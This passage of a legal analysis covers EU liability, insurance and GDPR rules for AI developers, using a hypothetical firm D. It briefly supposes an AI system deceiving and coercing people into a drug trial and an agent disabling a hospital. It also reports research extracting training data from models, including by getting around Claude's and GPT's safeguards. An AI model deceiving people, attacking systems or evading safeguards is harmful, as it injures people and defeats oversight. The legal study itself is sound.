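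Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims end in settlements. A developer may replace its models many times before a court rules on one of them. Under Article 19 of the directive, member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Publishing these judgments will help lawyers predict how courts will decide, but most settlements leave no judgment to publish. To address the delay, Weil argues that legislators should settle the main rules before the first cases, because companies respond to the liability they expect.

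### Collective redress

After a disaster, many victims would have losses too small to justify separate lawsuits. The EU's Collective Redress Directive (2020/1828) lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over defective products. The organisations can seek compensation or an order to stop a harmful practice. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Product Liability and AI* lists safeguards against abuse. Courts can dismiss clearly unfounded cases early, the organisations must disclose their funding, and consumers cannot join if the same company has already compensated them for the same matter.

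Irish law generally bans outsiders with no interest in a dispute from funding it, which makes it hard for non-profit organisations to bring large actions. The law firm still expects Ireland could become attractive for claims from across the EU, because it is an English-speaking common law country where disclosure of evidence is extensive. D's Irish subsidiary could be a convenient defendant there if it had imported D's product.

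Collective actions are for consumers. People who bought D's assistant would clearly qualify, but patients might not if D's internal agent had disabled their hospital. A collective action also does not increase the assets D has to pay victims. If victims won €50 billion from a company with €20 billion in assets, they would receive at most 40 cents per euro awarded, and less if banks or other creditors had to be paid first.

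### The old cap and the lack of a duty to insure

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Such a cap could have applied to an entire disaster caused by copies of one AI model. Article 15 of the new directive removes this option by forbidding national laws that limit liability towards the injured person, and recital 56 expressly mentions financial ceilings.

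Removing the cap makes a difference when D can pay. If a defect caused €5 billion in injury damages, D would owe the full amount in any member state. In the €200 billion disaster, D could still pay only €20 billion.

The directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance or set money aside for claims, but the Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance in an evaluation due by December 2030. D can also use contracts that require business customers to reimburse it for claims. A model US bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, would void such contracts for frontier developers.

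Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims if the liable company is insolvent or no company is liable. The European Parliament wanted to rule out public funding for these schemes, but Article 8(5) contains only a preference against it. A taxpayer-funded scheme would help victims without giving developers a reason to reduce the risk. A scheme funded by a levy on AI companies could also give them that reason if riskier developers paid more.

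*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect current policies to cover most or all kinds of AI losses seen so far, counting both developers' liability insurance and other businesses' own policies. It also notes that insurers are adding more exclusions as losses grow. Even without exclusions, policies large enough for today's losses might pay only a small part of a €200 billion claim.

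### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. The insurer would make more cautious decisions than the developer, and the developer would start paying for the risk when it deployed the model instead of after a disaster. A developer could not deploy the model if it could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself.

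If the law required D to insure claims of up to €100 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out €1 billion a year and would have to charge at least that much. If a safety measure then halved the risk and the premium, D would save €0.5 billion a year, five times what it would save without insurance. The insurance requirement would have to cover internal use as well as sales, or D could avoid it by using the model only internally.

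This assumes that insurers can estimate the risk and check whether D has reduced it. Van der Merwe and colleagues report doubts about how much insurers influence the companies they insure. Some AI risks may be impossible to insure because they are so uncertain and potentially so large. Weil would accept that some developers then could not deploy their models, and he admits that this makes his proposal partly advance regulation.

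He proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to address harm too large to insure. Courts would award them after near misses, where a model caused limited harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each another $20 million.

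In this simple form, the developer pays the right amount only if the dangerous deployment is certain to lead to a successful claim. If one in ten such deployments did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by ten, but a $20 billion award could bankrupt many developers and bring back the original problem. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely.

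Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger and says he would set the highest damages for failures whose prevention also reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, usually before they have seen how a system fails. He also acknowledges that American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensatory damages. He proposes that courts or legislatures change these rules.

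### Nuclear liability as a model

Nuclear law combines liability with compulsory insurance to deal with disasters that could bankrupt an operator. The Paris Convention, an international treaty, makes reactor operators solely liable, without proof of fault. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the convention provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed by several states. The total of €1.5 billion is less than 1% of the harm in D's example. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry.

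*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for AI catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, even without proof of fault, and it would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be capped at an amount well above what it could otherwise pay. Having a single defendant would reduce litigation and keep premiums lower.

A cap like this can improve a developer's incentives. With unlimited liability and no insurance, developer D expects to pay €0.2 billion a year. With a €60 billion cap and compulsory insurance for the full amount, D would pay at least €0.6 billion a year in premiums, if the insurer could find enough capital.

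Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model because it leaves the public to bear harm above the cap. He thinks this is easier to defend for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make power plants safe, but nobody knows how to do so for arbitrarily capable AI systems. His objection is strongest against a low cap. D's insolvency already leaves the public with most of the loss, so a high cap with insurance would be better than the present rules, even if unlimited insurance would be better still.

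Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI disasters. A reactor has a known site and operator, while an AI disaster may involve a developer, a company that modified the model and an unknown attacker. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident that insurance should cover.

### Liability as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability should supplement safety rules that apply before harm occurs. A rule can require a €300 million precaution even if bankruptcy would spare the developer most of the cost of a disaster. Rules also restrain companies that wrongly believe their models are safe. Courts would still be useful because they can judge situations that rule-makers did not foresee.

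Ramakrishnan argued in 2026 that relying on liability alone can be "perverse", because a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates documents that victims could later use against it. The directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence only partly counteracts this, because a company cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran. A legal duty to test models and record the results is a better answer.

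Weil agrees that some regulation is needed alongside liability, but he would make liability the main instrument. Regulators usually know less about a model than its developer does, and fixed rules give companies little reason to look for new safety methods. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Weil would subsidise that innovation instead of letting developers avoid paying for harm.

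The regulation-first view seems stronger for disasters that would bankrupt a developer, since neither insurers nor courts have reliable figures for such risks. The EU already takes this approach in Article 55 of the AI Act, which imposes duties whether or not anyone has been harmed. If D's internal model falls outside those duties, the EU has to rely on liability rules that are poorly suited to such risks.

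### Which proposals EU law allows

The directive harmonises claims for defective products but allows national liability rules based on other grounds, such as fault or an especially dangerous activity.

| Proposal | Claims for defective products | National claims on other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Probably not allowed | The directive does not prevent them |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably allowed | The directive does not prevent it |
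| A cap on liability | Not allowed | The directive does not prevent it |
| Liability of the developer alone | Not allowed | The directive does not prevent it |
| A fund for victims of insolvent companies | Allowed | The directive does not prevent it |

It is doubtful that EU countries could allow punitive damages in product claims, because Article 3 of the directive prohibits stricter national rules. Recital 23 lets countries decide how to calculate compensation, but damages for a catastrophe that did not happen do not compensate for any loss. Requiring insurance avoids this problem because it does not change who is liable or for what, and recital 11 leaves insurance schemes outside the directive. A national ban on selling uninsured models would also have to comply with the AI Act, which already harmonises many conditions for selling AI.

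An EU country could create nuclear-style liability for AI disasters that do not involve a defective product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours capped and exclusive liability for a narrow group of such accidents. But victims who could prove a defect could still sue the developer and other companies in the supply chain under the Product Liability Directive, without a cap. The directive excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international conventions, and the European Parliament and Council would have to amend it to give AI developers similar treatment.

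### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

According to Mason Hayes & Curran, both companies and individuals could have relied on the AI Liability Directive in fault-based claims for any damage that national law covers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link. A hospital or port damaged by D's agent might have benefited from that presumption, but probably not from the disclosure rules, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Making the claim easier to prove would not have increased D's ability to pay damages.

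In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a version of the proposal adapted to the AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended turning the proposal into a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

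The European Commission announced the withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules. These pressures may have made it easier for the Commission to abandon the proposal, but the timing does not show that they caused the withdrawal.

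Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the file, called the plan to withdraw the AI liability proposal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Parliament's consumer protection committee voted to continue work on AI liability, according to the law firm Wiggin. The Commission still formally withdrew the proposal by the end of July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

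Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* argues that ordinary civil liability and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough. This argument is more convincing when a customer has a faulty product than when an unknown agent attacks a company.

Nothing appears to have replaced the proposal by December 2026, despite the renewed calls in Parliament that October.

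## The GDPR and personal data in training runs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, applies when someone processes personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Under Article 4(2), processing includes collecting, storing and using data. Text scraped from the web contains many names, biographies and forum posts, so the GDPR can bind a developer before training starts, even if no product ever results. Product law, by contrast, depends on supply, and liability law depends on damage.

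The most detailed guidance on AI training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities. The opinion treats collecting data, preparing it and training on it as the "development phase" of a model. The EDPB expects authorities to ask what the model is for, including whether the developer intends to deploy it internally. D therefore cannot avoid the GDPR simply by using its model only internally.

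Most duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data. D decides what to scrape and what to train, so it is the controller. The company that rents out the French cluster works on D's instructions and is probably a processor, which has fewer duties.

### Establishments, customers and monitoring

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, wherever the computers are. The EU's Court of Justice reads this broadly. In *Google Spain* (2014), it applied the GDPR's predecessor to a search engine run from California because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. According to a 2022 judgment of Italy's highest court, cited by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), an establishment requires a stable organisation with real activity, but even minimal activity is enough.

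D's Irish subsidiary is clearly an establishment, but the training must also take place in the context of its activities. That is easy to show if the Dublin engineers chose training data or wrote software for the run. The engineers are helping to prepare D's next model, so the next run is probably covered. The first run is less certain if Dublin handled only payroll at the time. *Google Spain* would not help an authority much, because nobody in Dublin earns money from the model.

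Renting the French cluster would probably not be enough to make the GDPR apply to D. In its 2018 guidelines, the Board says that a foreign company does not become subject to the GDPR merely by hiring a processor in the Union. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced would probably have covered D's rented computers, because it applied to foreign companies that used "equipment" in a member state, but the GDPR dropped that test. The processor must still keep the data secure and maintain records, and the French authority could inspect it. If D stationed its own technicians at the cluster, they might amount to an establishment.

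Article 3(2) covers companies with no establishment in the Union if they process data about people in the Union and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

If D closed its Dublin office and trained the same model in Texas on the same text, it would not meet the first test, because it offers nothing to Europeans. The test would be harder to apply if D planned to sell the model in Europe later. The Italian authority applied the GDPR to OpenAI from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before OpenAI had an EU subsidiary. OpenAI challenged this, but the Tribunale di Roma did not decide the point. Training a model for European customers is arguably related to serving them, because they pay for the model. An authority would still need evidence that D intended to serve European customers when it trained the model.

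The monitoring test does not fit ordinary scraping well either. Recital 24 refers to tracking people online and profiling them. Under the 2018 guidelines, collecting data online does not automatically count as monitoring, because the purpose matters. D collects text to teach its model language and does not track anyone in particular. The Texas run would therefore probably fall outside the GDPR, even though the text contained posts by millions of Europeans.

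### Legitimate interest as a legal basis

Where the GDPR applies, D needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. It could not practically ask millions of people for consent, so it would have to rely on its "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f). D must show that it has such an interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that people's rights do not override that interest.

A legitimate interest has to be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example. "Building a coding assistant for our engineers" would probably be precise enough, while "advancing artificial intelligence" probably would not. A developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its uses yet, but the EDPB expects the developer to describe at least the type of model and what the model should be able to do. According to the EDPB's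 opinion, an interest may be unlawful if the processing violates copyright or involves a practice that the AI Act prohibits.

To show necessity, D must prove that no less intrusive method would work as well. If D could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. If D wants a coding tool, an authority could ask why D did not train it only on source code and manuals. D could reasonably answer that a model learns to follow instructions from ordinary prose, which mentions people, but that does not explain why D needs anyone's real email address. The EDPB suggests replacing names and addresses with fake ones, particularly in language model training, where it often does not matter whom a text is about.

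The last step is to balance D's interest against those of the people in the data. Authorities should consider where the data came from, whether it was public, and whether people could expect this use. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. Someone who asked a forum about her debts in 2011 had no relationship with D and could hardly have foreseen its training run. According to the opinion, indiscriminate scraping can also make people feel watched and censor themselves.

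D can improve its legal position by taking precautions that the law doesn't require. It could leave out websites on sensitive subjects and respect robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs what not to collect. It could also wait between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object. Controls against misuse, such as phishing, also help.

A developer that filtered its data and announced its plans would have a good chance of passing this test, while one that scraped everything in secret would probably fail. This is a problem for companies that want to keep internal models confidential, because Article 14 normally requires them to inform people whose data they obtained from other sources. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB interprets it strictly.

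### Sensitive data and the right to object

Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other matters unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of these exceptions. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies.

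Developers would most like to use the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court requires that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone. A politician's post about her own party membership would qualify, but a neighbour's post about the politician's depression would not. Any large collection of web text contains posts that reveal someone else's sensitive data, so on a literal reading almost every large training run subject to the GDPR is illegal. Filtering reduces the number of such posts but can't remove every one.

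Article 21 also lets people object, for reasons relating to their particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interest. D must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right is useful only to people who know that D has their data, and D can respect it much more easily before training than after the text has influenced the weights. There is a separate dispute about whether the weights themselves contain personal data and whether an authority can order a developer to delete them.

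### Can an impact assessment cover other dangers?

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A training run on scraped text from millions of people almost certainly qualifies. D must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will address them. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires D to consult the data protection authority before starting the run, which is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring a permit for training. The authority normally has eight weeks to give advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing.

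The GDPR's wording gives some support for using data protection impact assessments to address dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. Article 35(1) refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", which is broader than privacy, and Recital 75 includes physical damage among the risks of processing. The EDPB also mentions risks to people's safety when someone uses a model with malicious intent.

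But the risk must come from processing personal data. A model might help a stalker because it has learned where people live and work, and D would have to assess that risk. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have learned this from virology papers, and removing every personal detail from the training text would leave the danger unchanged. Article 35(7) also requires the assessment to cover only risks to "data subjects", the people whose data D processes. D could include weapons risks voluntarily, but an authority could hardly penalise it for leaving them out.

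The assessment also depends heavily on D's honesty, because D writes it and doesn't have to publish it. The authority sees the assessment only if it asks for it or if D admits that a high risk remains. D can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to carry out an assessment.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The best-known case on AI training is the Italian data protection authority's investigation of OpenAI. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened it after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including a public information campaign.

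On 2 November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The authority found that OpenAI had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data. Other findings concerned transparency, age checks and OpenAI's failure to notify the authority of a data breach.

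The Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had issued it. Under the one-stop shop system, the authority of the EU country where a company has its establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian authority had formally begun proceedings. The Italian authority argued that it remained responsible for infringements completed before the recognition. The court ruled that it should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

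The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said the next day that the court had overturned the substance of the decision. The full reasons, published on 28 May, do not support that description. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, which relays an analysis by legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore does not change the law on training, but it shows that a company can move a pending case to another country by opening an office there.

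In enforcing against generative AI, European authorities have achieved more by stopping the use of particular data than by fining developers. The Cross-Border Data Forum sums up this enforcement as "one fine, zero survivors", but that overlooks the €5 million that the Italian authority fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, in 2025.

### Orders and undertakings in Ireland

The clearest example of such an intervention is the Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) action against X. In May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok. In August, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. The DPC then dropped the court case and, on the same day, asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models.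 In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of posts to train Grok.

The Commission could act without waiting for Grok to harm anyone, and it obtained a result faster than most courts could have ruled. It could probably use the same procedure against D if the training came within the GDPR. But X only had to leave the posts out of the training data, and it could keep training Grok without showing that the model was safe.

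In June 2024, Meta agreed to a request from the Irish Data Protection Commission to postpone its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It revived the plan in 2025 with clearer notices and simpler objection forms. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, and Meta began training a few days later.

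The Cologne judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they relied partly on the fact that Meta used only public posts and that users could object or make their posts private. They also declined to read Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data literally. Where a post contained such data about someone else, they considered the prohibition to apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the data.

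This makes training on web text workable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rule on mixed data. The ruling also came in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination. D would have difficulty relying on the ruling anyway, because Meta could notify its users and let them object in their accounts, whereas D has no contact with the people whose text it scraped.

### Clearview and the collection of fines abroad

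Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the Union, scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition search engine for police forces. Several authorities held that it monitored people's behaviour under Article 3(2), because its database links photographs of the same person from different places and times. They imposed large fines and ordered it to stop and to delete Europeans' data.

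| Authority | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the infringements continued |

These fines total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch penalty. Clearview maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It has no European assets for an authority to seize, and American courts have no general duty to collect a European regulator's fines. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, which could matter if a manager travelled to Europe.

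In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, Clearview appealed a fine of about £7.5 million and won at first instance in 2023. The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025, accepting that a company's processing can be related to monitoring even when its customers do the monitoring. EU courts need not follow the ruling, but under the same reasoning the GDPR could apply to a foreign developer that trains a model for a client who profiles Europeans.

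D is easier for the authorities to reach than Clearview because it has an Irish subsidiary. The Texas version of D would be in a better position than Clearview, because the authorities would first have to show that the GDPR applied to it at all. They also couldn't make its service less valuable by punishing its European customers, as they could with Clearview, because D has no customers in Europe.

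### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, the package behind the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, also has a data protection part, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and which is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c in the GDPR that would let a company rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data for developing or operating AI, where the processing is necessary. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the company would still have to pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object.

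The member states' governments changed their position in the Council several times. They kept the provision in February 2026 but rejected it in April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described that rejection as final, but the provision later returned. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that it was reduced to a recital in May and restored to the articles in September as Article 88 bis.

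The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* counts Germany among the supporters, but Rudl's account is more likely to be right because it explains the German government's objections. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The existing rules therefore still applied in December 2026.

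Critics disagree about how much Article 88 bis would change. According to The Paypers, the privacy group noyb believes companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest, and its founder Max Schrems speaks of a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. European Law Blog reads the article as settling in advance only that a company's interest is legitimate, so the company would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test. It warns that a favourable answer on legitimacy could influence the other two parts of the test. This narrower reading fits the wording better, because the three-part test in Article 6 would stay as it is.

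The change would mainly help D show a legitimate interest, which D needs little help with because a coding assistant is already a fairly clear one. The accompanying exception for sensitive data, a new Article 9(2)(k), would matter more. It would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training sets, which would remove the risk that a single post about a neighbour's illness makes the whole run unlawful. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the May text would require a developer that could not erase the data without disproportionate effort to protect it against further processing. The exception would not cover data that users enter in prompts.

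The Council also wants a single EU-wide list of processing that is likely to create a high risk, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. If the list included large-scale AI training, developers could no longer argue that they do not need an impact assessment. The Council seems to offer a weaker right to object than the Commission does. The Paypers reports that the Council's text refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which depends on a person's particular situation.

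### Training with less personal data

A developer that doesn't want to depend on these rules can try to keep personal data out of the training set by automatically deleting names and contact details, or by using synthetic data, which is text that another model has written. Neither method avoids the GDPR entirely. Filtering scraped text counts as processing, so the developer needs a legal basis for both collecting and cleaning the text. Synthetic text can repeat facts about real people if the model that wrote it had learned them. Even without names, a description such as "the surgeon who ran the only clinic in the village in 2015" may identify someone.

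If D did manage to remove all the personal data, or bought text that someone else had cleaned, the training would fall outside the GDPR, though the model would be no safer. The necessity test pushes developers towards filtered data, because better filtering makes it harder to justify using the original. As companies complied, the GDPR would therefore have less influence over training.

When the GDPR applies, the authorities can demand information, inspect premises and prohibit processing, but only to enforce data protection law. If the Irish Commission learned during an inspection that D's internal model could break into hospital networks, it could not prohibit the training for that reason. It would need to find a data protection infringement, such as a missing legal basis. D could challenge an order that used such an infringement as a pretext, or it could comply by removing the personal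 data and then continue the run.

An authority would also have to find out about the model, and D has no public users who might complain. Someone in Munich could ask D under Article 15 whether it holds her data, but she would first need a reason to suspect a company that had never offered her anything.

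## Model weights as personal data under the GDPR

After its training run, D could delete the scraped text and keep only the weights. Whether the GDPR still applies to D's storage, use and copying of the model depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, each copy is a further use of that data, so D needs a legal basis for making the copy, must keep it secure and may send it out of the EU only on certain conditions. If they don't, the GDPR applies to the training run and afterwards only to personal data that people enter into the system or find in its answers. European authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data.

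### Hamburg's argument from fragments

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models do not store personal data. Before training, a program splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. It may learn that "ller" often follows "Mü", but it has no entry for Mia Müller. The authority also rejects comparing model weights to encrypted files, because no key can restore the whole training text from the weights.

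The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The Hamburg authority argues that each of these refers to a particular person, while a fragment of a word does not. On this view, a company can store a language model on its server without any data protection duties, and nobody can demand that it correct or erase their data in the model. People still have rights over the system's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority took a similar position in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report.

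The argument about fragments would also imply that ordinary documents about people are not personal data. A letter about Mia Müller on a laptop consists of bytes that also occur in thousands of other files, but the letter is still personal data. It also matters little that no key restores everything. The GDPR protects each person separately, so it should be enough that someone can recover the information about one of them.

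Hamburg also argues, more practically, that extracting training data from a model may not count as a means of identification, because the Court counts only means that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise and may be illegal in Germany. Researchers also need the original training data to prove that the model did not make up a plausible answer. But a stalker who obtains a woman's real phone number can call her without proving that it came from the training data.

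### The EDPB's test

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including after an accidental disclosure. A model whose purpose is to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

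The EDPB accepts that an authority may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. This helps D in Dublin, but D would still have to consider what a thief could do with the weights. Filters that stop a system from printing phone numbers reduce the risk from queries, but someone who holds the weights can run them without the filters.

D must also be able to prove its claim. It should document how it chose and filtered its sources, which attacks it tested, and how large the training set was compared with the number of weights. A successful test shows only that the model resists the attacks D tried. If an authority cannot confirm from D's records that it took effective measures, the authority can find that D breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

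The law firm *VISCHER (2024)* takes a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they appeared often in training. It compares the prompt to a key to coded data, so whether the data is personal depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that retrieves it in a given application. This approach might favour D in Dublin, because its engineers have little reason to ask a coding tool about private individuals. It would be less helpful once a copy went to a partner that planned to use the model differently.

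### How much models memorise

Researchers usually measure memorisation by comparing a model's output with text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021. They selected 1,800 outputs that looked likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Among the confirmed outputs, 46 contained people's names (not counting news reports) and 32 contained contact details. Because of how the outputs were selected, one third is not the rate at which GPT-2 normally produces memorised text.

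In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT, spending about $200 on queries. They checked the outputs against nine terabytes of web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested for personal details contained memorised ones, such as email addresses or phone numbers. The Hamburg authority objects that the $200 leaves out the researchers' time and expertise and the cost of the comparison. The objection is fair for an ordinary user, but a criminal group or a state could pay for all of these.

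Such studies show what a determined attacker can extract from a model, while others estimate how much training data it has memorised. In a later study, Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set. Larger models memorised more, and all models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the training data.

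Recent results for books are much higher. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that, for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing a given 50-token passage. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had recovered 95.8% of the same book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models but not those of the other two.

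These figures are weak evidence of how much models memorize about private people, because the web contains many copies of Harry Potter but perhaps only one of a forum post about someone's debts. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for much larger models than they tested, a model with 100 billion weights could store about 45 gigabytes, while its training text may run to tens of terabytes. Such a model could not store most of its training text, but 45 gigabytes is still enough to hold details about a great many people.

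The EDPB's test is whether the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model is insignificant for every person, so even a low average rate doesn't make a model anonymous. On the published evidence, a large model trained on ordinary web text would probably fail this test unless its developer had taken unusual precautions. One such precaution is differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of training text can influence the weights. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, and reported in 2025 that it found no detectable memorisation. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and few frontier developers would accept that loss.

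### Song lyrics in the weights

A German court has accepted that weights can contain protected content, although in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their presence in the weights was itself a copy under copyright law, even though they existed only as probabilities. The court also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because it allows copies for analysing works but not the lasting storage of whole works in a model.

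*GEMA v OpenAI* weakens Hamburg's technical argument, since song lyrics are also split into tokens and turned into numbers, but it does not decide the GDPR question. For copyright, the court asked whether the model contained the lyrics in a form from which they could be made perceptible again. Under the GDPR, the information must also relate to a person who can be identified by reasonably likely means. The nine famous songs in the case are also far easier to memorise than most facts about private individuals. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

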